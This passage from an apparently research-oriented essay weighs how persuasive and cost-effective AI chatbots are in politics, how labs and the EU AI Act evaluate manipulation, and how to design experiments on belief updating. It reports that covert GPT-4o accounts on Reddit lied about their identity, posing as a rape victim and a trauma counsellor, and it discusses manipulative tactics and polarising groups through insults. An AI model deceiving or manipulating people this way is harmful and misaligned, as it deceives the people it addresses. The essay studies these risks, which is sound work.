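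An actor who knew which of these rules a minister followed could plan around it, working through people she trusts if she discounted opposing messages, or finding new arguments if she tired of hearing the same point. Evidence about real decision-makers is scarce. The closest result in the research on parallel updating comes from the flat-tax article, which moved policy professionals in the intended direction, but only about half as far as it moved online workers. Human advisers with their own agendas have also surrounded politicians for centuries without gaining full control of them. This is somewhat reassuring as long as the politician can still understand the decision and hear from advisers who disagree.

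### Who will hold the conversation?

A simple product separates exposure from persuasiveness:

change across the population = share reached × average change among those reached × fraction that lasts

Experiments measure the second term, and follow-up surveys measure the third. Paying participants to talk to a chatbot fixes the first at nearly 100%.

In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns used chatbots to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try to change voters' minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people in the texting business expected a revolution, while others thought AI could not fix a limited and annoying medium. The sceptics look closer to the truth so far. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted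 voters replied to the chatbot. Even if everyone who replied had moved 13 points, roughly the effect AI has in experiments, the average targeted voter would have moved only 0.2 points.

By the same arithmetic, slow drift looks more serious than its tiny effect suggests. A one-point shift among everyone who used an assistant would be more than four times that 0.2-point average, and the company behind the assistant would not have to persuade anyone to start a conversation with it.

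In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of exposing people to a persuasive chatbot. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. In the second, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change, that is $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people a dollar to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them from a survey panel lowered it to $48.

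Chen and colleagues estimated that video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, at about five cents per view. They assumed that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect, because people outside an experiment may ignore it, but that the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The next table shows how much the cost comparison depends on this choice.

| Share of the experimental effect that survives in real use | Cost per persuaded voter, advertisement | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot |
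|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

Chen and colleagues compare the advertisement in the bottom row with the chatbot in the top row. There is some reason for this, since someone who chooses to answer a chatbot is at least paying attention. But they had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive, and the median answer was 14%. At that rate the advertisement costs $7, far less than the most favourable figure for the chatbot. The chatbot is cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, and that people recruited through Meta engaged less than paid participants did.

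The number of people who will talk to the chatbot is also limited. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar on Meta, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw the offer and responded at that rate, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, again assuming the full experimental effect.

Newer models are more persuasive, but this doesn't change the conclusion much. In Chen and colleagues' first 2026 experiment, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. An improvement of that size would cut the cost of persuading a voter by about a third, whereas the assumption about real-world attention can change it a hundredfold.

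### Why the effects have not appeared outside experiments

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the easy part and thinks winning attention and producing lasting change are much harder. Tadepalli agrees that experiments make persuasion too easy, because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source.

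Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is a weak test because advertisements are not conversations, many other things move votes, and a shift of 0.2 points would be undetectable in an election result. The lack of visible effects is good evidence that AI conversation has not yet swung elections, but it is also consistent with chatbots being very persuasive and almost nobody talking politics with them.

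One case from outside the laboratory supports that reading. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit debate forum that Freeborn and colleagues studied. The accounts seem to have changed more minds than 98% of the forum's users. They also often lied about who they were, including by posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had asked for arguments, so exposure was largely not a problem. Linch still puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere. That seems a fair estimate of AI's influence today, but it combines how well AI argues with how many people listen, and the number of listeners could change quickly.

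Effects that fade can still matter if the decision is near. The tuition conversations had an effect of 13 points on the day and 5 points five weeks later, so a campaign that held them just before a vote would pay $18 to $28 per persuaded voter instead of $48 to $74. Advertisements would also benefit from late timing, but their prices rise as an election approaches. Decay makes no difference when a chatbot persuades someone to transfer money that same afternoon.

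A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. If one user in a thousand is so susceptible that a chatbot moves her by 80 points, she adds less than a tenth of a point to the average, and an experiment with 1,000 participants has a 37% chance of including nobody like her. Such rare effects hardly matter for an election forecast, but they could be the whole threat for spirals and for influence on decision-makers.

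### Backfire as a shield and as a weapon

If backfire were common, it would protect a campaign's opponents, because every argument they heard would strengthen their original view. It would also help anyone who wanted to make a group more extreme. In the earlier example, ten messages lowered a person's belief in a claim from 0.20 to 0.08 under the backfire rule. An actor who wanted her to reject the claim would therefore send her arguments for it, and a chatbot could write thousands of them.

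Civil arguments usually move opponents towards the message, so opponents can't rely on their own stubbornness to protect them. Hostile messages may push them away, as Velez and Liu's experiments with insults and the month-long Twitter experiment suggest. An actor might therefore still be able to harden a group's views by posing as its opponents and insulting it. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 conversations, replies that challenged or rebutted participants were associated with smaller shifts in opinion, although stubborn participants may have provoked more rebuttals.

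Hardening a group in this way takes little skill at argument, so a model that does badly on a persuasion test could still be dangerous here. It also requires far less cooperation from the audience, since people can read an insult in their feed without agreeing to a conversation.

### What laboratories and the law count as manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and argues against costlier security for such a model because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That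 reasoning applies better to mass persuasion and slow drift than to influence on a single official, who could make a disastrous decision the same day.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason, and counts it as a harm even when it fails. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the US and India, rated a view about public policy, investment or health from 0 to 100. They then either had a slanted conversation of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro or read slanted cards, and gave a final rating.

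The scoring counts people who began on the opposite side from the model as successes if they cross the midpoint, and people who began neutral or on the model's side as successes if their view grows stronger. If the ratings are read as probabilities, success does not track the size of the Bayesian update. Moving someone from 5 to 45 takes a message with a likelihood ratio of about 16 but counts as a failure, while moving someone from 48 to 52 takes a ratio of about 1.2 and counts as a success. The scoring also hides backfire, because an opponent who goes from 30 to 10 scores the same as one who stays at 30. And since each person has only one conversation, the test cannot distinguish satiation from steady accumulation, even though Google's threshold refers to a course of interactions.

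On public policy, telling the model to use tactics such as fear and guilt raised the share of its replies that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but this version was not clearly more effective than one that had only a hidden goal. Whether a regulator would see more manipulation in the policy conversations therefore depends on whether the regulator defines it by the model's methods or by its results. On health, the version told to use these tactics did change more people's minds.

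Other laboratories' tests assume even less about how people update. Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for rating the political persuasiveness of its o1 model mainly by asking people how persuasive its messages seemed. Such ratings rarely match real effects, and a test that never measures a change in belief can't support any update rule. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks. Anthropic's 2024 test measured agreement before and after an argument, but it used a single message, so it could not show what a second message would add. Chen and colleagues also found its design unclear.

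The EU's AI Act defines manipulation by its consequences. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues note, only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Deciding whether a technique distorted someone's behaviour means comparing what she did with what she would otherwise have done, which doesn't presuppose an update rule. An average shift in attitudes is poor evidence of such a distortion, since the petition experiments found almost no relationship between changing people's attitudes and getting them to act. The ban should be easiest to apply to a chatbot that talks one person into a ruinous investment. It would be much harder to apply to an assistant that shifted millions of users' attitudes by a single point, because nobody could identify a user whose decision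 had changed, even if the shift had decided a close vote.

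## How can a study find out which rule its participants follow?

A study can exclude an update rule only if that rule predicts a different result from the other rules, and no single comparison distinguishes them all. A study that shows each participant one message cannot distinguish Bayesian updating from satiation, and a study whose chatbot only agrees with people cannot distinguish Bayesian updating from backfire. Researchers therefore have to randomize several factors in the same experiment, such as the number of messages and whether the chatbot agrees with the participant.

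| What the researchers do | What they can then compare | What this helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask several questions about the starting belief | People who reliably start on opposite sides | Real differences between the sides from noisy answers |
| Randomise arguments for and against | One side's response to welcome and unwelcome arguments | Biased assimilation and backfire from equal weighting |
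| Randomise people to one, three or ten messages | What each further message adds | Steady accumulation from satiation |
| Repeat a point or make a new one, from the same source or another | What one more message adds after influence has levelled off | Satiation from tiring of a source |
| State how reliable the source is | The same argument from a better and a worse source | Distrust of a source from a wish to keep one's view |
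| Ask for the belief after each turn | The path as well as the endpoint | Gradual change from a single jump |
| Ask again after weeks and months | The share of each gain that remains | Lasting change from decay |

Several questions are better than one because a single answer is noisy, and noise produces regression to the mean. If people's answers to one question have a correlation of 0.5 with their answers on a later day, their average answers to four equally good questions have a correlation of about 0.8. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also suggest asking people how well formed their belief is, since people can answer inconsistently when the question is vague or when they have never made up their minds.

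Researchers also have to decide when to ask. Asking just before the argument can prime people to think about the subject, while asking afterwards lets the argument affect the answer. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) shows that, without further assumptions, researchers can learn little from either approach about how an effect differs between groups. Asking in a separate survey a week or two earlier should reduce priming, but some people will not return for the main study.

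In many AI experiments, the chatbot argues only against the participant's first answer. If people on one side then update more than people on the other, the cause could be the side they started on or the direction of the argument. Randomising the direction lets a study separate the two.

Randomising the order of mixed arguments provides another test at no extra cost. Suppose an undecided woman hears one argument for a claim and then one against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction. If she is Bayesian, she ends at 0.50, as she would in the reverse order. With base-rate neglect (α at 0.5), the later argument has more influence, and she ends at 0.45. If she gives arguments against her current view a quarter of their weight, the earlier argument has more influence, and she ends at 0.58.

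Telling participants how reliable a source is is useful only if they believe it. Kovach and colleagues found that stating their AI's accuracy barely changed how accurate participants thought it was, so researchers should also ask participants how reliable they think the source is.

### An invented example

All the results in this example are invented. A chatbot sends people one, three or ten messages for or against the claim that a new bus lane would shorten journeys. The messages on each side all make the same point in different words. Average belief in the claim starts at 0.30 among opponents and 0.70 among supporters, and a control group's average does not change. Each average is accurate to within about 0.02.

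The table shows beliefs after messages in favour. The predictions use a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which researchers in a real study would have to estimate from the groups that received one message. As in earlier examples, people with beliefs below 0.5 give these messages a quarter of full weight under biased assimilation and minus a quarter under backfire.

| | Opponents after 1 | After 3 | After 10 | Supporters after 1 | After 3 | After 10 |
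|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, each message taken as fresh evidence | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Biased assimilation | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Backfire | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Satiation, weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
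| Satiation, weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| **Invented result** | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Opponents moved towards the message, which rules out backfire for the average opponent. They stopped far short of 0.96, so they did not treat ten messages as ten pieces of new evidence. Supporters also moved, which rules out two more rules. Base-rate neglect of this size predicts that supporters would stay at about 0.70, and the inertial rule from the age-guessing experiment predicts that messages in favour would not move people who already agree.

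The messages against the claim test biased assimilation more directly. One of them lowered opponents' belief in the claim from 0.30 to 0.22, which divides their odds by about 1.5. One message in favour multiplied their odds by about 1.5, so opponents gave welcome and unwelcome messages roughly equal weight. A mild bias is still possible, because the true figure after one favourable message could be as low as 0.37, the edge of the margin of error. Opponents would then be giving that message about four fifths of full weight.

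The two satiation formulas make the same predictions for up to three messages, but at ten messages their predictions for opponents differ by nine points, so an experiment that stopped at three could not have distinguished them.

Two other explanations still fit the results. People may have tired of the chatbot, or they may be Bayesians who suspect that messages from one source overlap. To test these explanations, the researchers send an eleventh message to opponents who have reached 0.50. If they gave the message full weight, they would move to 0.60. In the invented results, they stay at 0.50 when the same source repeats the old point, move to 0.59 when the same source makes a new point, and move to 0.51 when a new source repeats the old point.

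Under either explanation, people should have listened to the new source, unless they were Bayesians who thought it had copied the first. Telling participants how the new source got its information would test that possibility. If it is ruled out, satiation is the best remaining explanation.

A later survey could still show that the extra messages made the change last longer. If everyone keeps 40% of the gain after a month, opponents who received ten messages will be at 0.38 and those who received one at about 0.34. If the ten-message group is still at 0.45, repetition has slowed the decay, even though it added little to the initial gain.

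### How many people it takes

The example has 12 groups, counting both sides, both directions and three doses. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, each group needs nearly 400 people for its average to be accurate to within two points. That is about 4,600 people before adding a control group.

Comparing effects takes more people than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

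people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / effect)²

For an effect of five points, that means 251 people in each of two groups, or about 500 in all. Testing whether supporters move further than opponents requires estimating an interaction, which is a difference between two effects. Each effect now comes from half the sample, and subtracting one uncertain number from another adds uncertainty, so the standard error doubles. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, the study needs 16 times as many people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains this rule of thumb.

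The next table applies the same arithmetic to opponents who respond less than supporters do, when supporters move five points.

| How opponents respond | Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 points | 2,000 |
| A quarter as much as supporters | 3.75 points | 3,600 |
| Half as much | 2.5 points | 8,000 |
| Nine tenths as much | 0.5 points | 200,000 |

A study of ordinary size can therefore detect a strong bias but has almost no chance of detecting a slight one. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against the common shortcut of concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. With 250 supporters and 250 opponents, that pattern will often arise by chance even when both sides respond equally.

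Rare backfire is even harder to detect. In an earlier example, 95 people in 100 moved ten points towards a message and five moved ten points away. Even if researchers could identify people like those five in advance, they would have to screen about 2,500 people to find the roughly 126 they need. In practice they can only guess who will backfire. If half the people in the group they pick backfire and half are persuaded, the effects cancel, and no sample size would reveal the backfire from the group's average. Testing the same person on many claims is more promising, because someone who really backfires should move away from the message more often than chance would explain.

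### Does asking change the answer?

Asking participants about a belief several times could distort it. They may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or take a second question as an invitation to change their minds. There is experimental evidence of distortion in both directions.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs in six experiments and found no clear sign that asking people a question before the treatment as well as after it changed the results. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reported a much larger test with 13,163 Americans. Effects were about 20% smaller on average when people answered twice, and putting more questions between the two answers did not reduce this difference.

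In *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, McDonald and Hanmer (2023) found the opposite when they asked people for their views again after every argument. An argument about corruption lowered support for making Washington, D.C. a state by 2.2 points among people who answered once and by 9.2 points among people who answered repeatedly. An argument that negotiating drug prices could limit access to new medicines lowered support by 23 points among people who answered once and by 51 points among those who answered repeatedly. The first gap could be due to chance, but the second is very large. People who answered repeatedly may have been rating the argument they had just read instead of the policy.

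McDonald and Hanmer's design is closer to asking after each chatbot turn, so their result is more worrying for studies of conversations. Jordan and colleagues have stronger evidence about asking once before and once after.

Either distortion can look like an update rule or hide one. A participant who shifts her answer 20% of the way back towards her first one will seem to underreact to evidence. If each new question prompts another revision, later messages will seem to keep working and satiation will be harder to see. Moore and colleagues, who asked after every turn, acknowledge that repeated questions may change how people respond.

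A study can address this by also randomising when it asks participants for their beliefs. Some participants answer only at the end, some before and after, and some after every turn. If the groups' final beliefs match, the turn-by-turn path is more believable. If they don't, the gap measures how much the repeated questions distorted the participants' answers.

Asking beforehand also makes results more precise. In the three experiments where Jordan and colleagues compared separate groups, it cut the standard error by 31% to 48%. Whether the added precision outweighs the bias depends on the question. For example, with a standard deviation of 20, asking beforehand might shrink a true effect of five points by 20% and cut the standard error by 40%. Asking only afterwards would then estimate the average effect more accurately in studies with more than about 1,000 people. For an interaction of 2.5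 points, asking beforehand would remain more accurate up to about 16,000 people. Studies of update rules mostly need to estimate interactions, so they should usually ask beforehand.

Putting each person through several conditions saves money, but an earlier condition may change the response to a later one. Researchers often test for this carryover and pool all the data if they find none. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that this is unsafe because the carryover test has less power than the test for the main effect. When they added an artificial carryover effect to real data, the usual test missed it. Data from each person's first condition can still be analyzed as a valid experiment. Satiation is itself a kind of carryover, so a study of it has a further reason for caution and should assign different doses to different people.

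Follow-up surveys lose participants. Swire-Thompson and colleagues kept 88% to 92% of theirs over three weeks, but fewer will return after six months. If the participants whose beliefs changed most are the least likely to return, the survey will overstate how much the change decays.

### When people follow different rules

Even a precisely measured average can fail to describe anyone in the group. If a message with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves a group's average belief from 0.20 to 0.27, the group looks Bayesian. But the average would also be 0.27 if 88 people in 100 ignored the message and stayed at 0.20 while the other 12 jumped to 0.80. A second, equally strong message would distinguish the two cases. The Bayesian group would rise to 0.36, while the mixed group would stay at 0.27 if the same 88 people ignored the message again and the other 12 moved no further.

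In the age-guessing experiment, the quasi-Bayesian rule did worst on the pooled data. But when Kovach and colleagues compared the three basic rules separately for each participant, it did best for 38% of them, compared with 35% for the contraction rule and 28% for the inertial rule.

A mixture model treats each person's rule as unknown and estimates both the share of people who follow each rule and the probability that any particular person follows it. The method needs many answers per person. Kovach and colleagues had 160, which is feasible for photographs of faces but not for arguments about immigration. The method also can assign people only to rules the researchers listed. About 8.5% of the participants never changed an estimate, and their answers fit every rule equally well because each rule allows a person to give her prior all the weight.

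### Testing a rule on new data

A rule with more adjustable numbers will usually fit existing data better, even if it is wrong. Researchers can guard against this by fitting each rule to part of the data and using it to predict the rest. Kovach and colleagues did so 100 times, fitting the rules to a random 70% of the answers and predicting the other 30%. The quasi-Bayesian rule had a larger error than the contraction and inertial rules every time.

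They also tested how well each rule could fit random data, generated so that beliefs moved towards the advice and higher priors led to higher posteriors. The contraction rule, which has four adjustable parameters, fitted these data almost perfectly, with only 2.3% of the error from assuming that nobody updates. The basic inertial rule, which has one parameter, left 56.5% of that error. The two rules predicted the real data about equally well, but the inertial rule's success is better evidence because it could more easily have failed.

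Random splits are a weak test of forecasting because the held-out answers come from the same people in the same conditions. Holding out a whole dose is a better test. In the bus-lane example, researchers could fit both satiation formulas to the groups that received one or three messages, then predict opponents' belief after ten. The formulas predict 0.49 and 0.58, and the invented result is 0.50.

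### What a simulation should report

Researchers who use simulated people cannot learn from them which rule real people follow. They can show readers how far their conclusions depend on the rule they chose. A minimum report has four parts:

1. the update rule, as an equation or, if a language model plays the person, as the full prompt with examples of the belief changes it produced
2. the rule's parameters and where they came from
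3. the main result under at least two rival rules
4. a comparison with the beliefs of real people over the course of a conversation.

A model may not follow the rule named in its prompt. Cheng and colleagues checked by giving models the same trial evidence in opposite orders, which should make no difference to a Bayesian. Researchers can easily run the same check on any simulation described as using Bayes' rule.

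A study should give a source for its parameter values, because values estimated in one setting may not apply in another. For example, values of α and β fitted to advice about strangers' ages can't be assumed to hold for arguments about abortion. If no good estimate exists, the report should label the values as guesses and show a range.

A study should choose rival rules that could overturn its result. In the bus-lane example, ten messages leave opponents' belief at 0.96 under Bayes, 0.62 under biased assimilation and 0.49 under satiation. A forecast that most opponents would end up convinced holds only under Bayes.

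The comparison with people must use answers that the simulator has not seen. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows why. Three language models played survey respondents and answered six questions about access to transport. Each respondent's 2025 answers to the same questions were in the prompt, and the models simply repeated them. Average answers had hardly changed in a year, so the models appeared to predict the 2026 answers almost exactly.

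Persuasion studies can make the same mistake, because they give the simulated person a real participant's starting belief. About half of the people in Moore and colleagues' data barely changed their beliefs, so a program that always repeated the starting belief would look accurate for them. Researchers should report that program's error next to their simulator's, and compare simulated and real beliefs after every turn as well as at the end.
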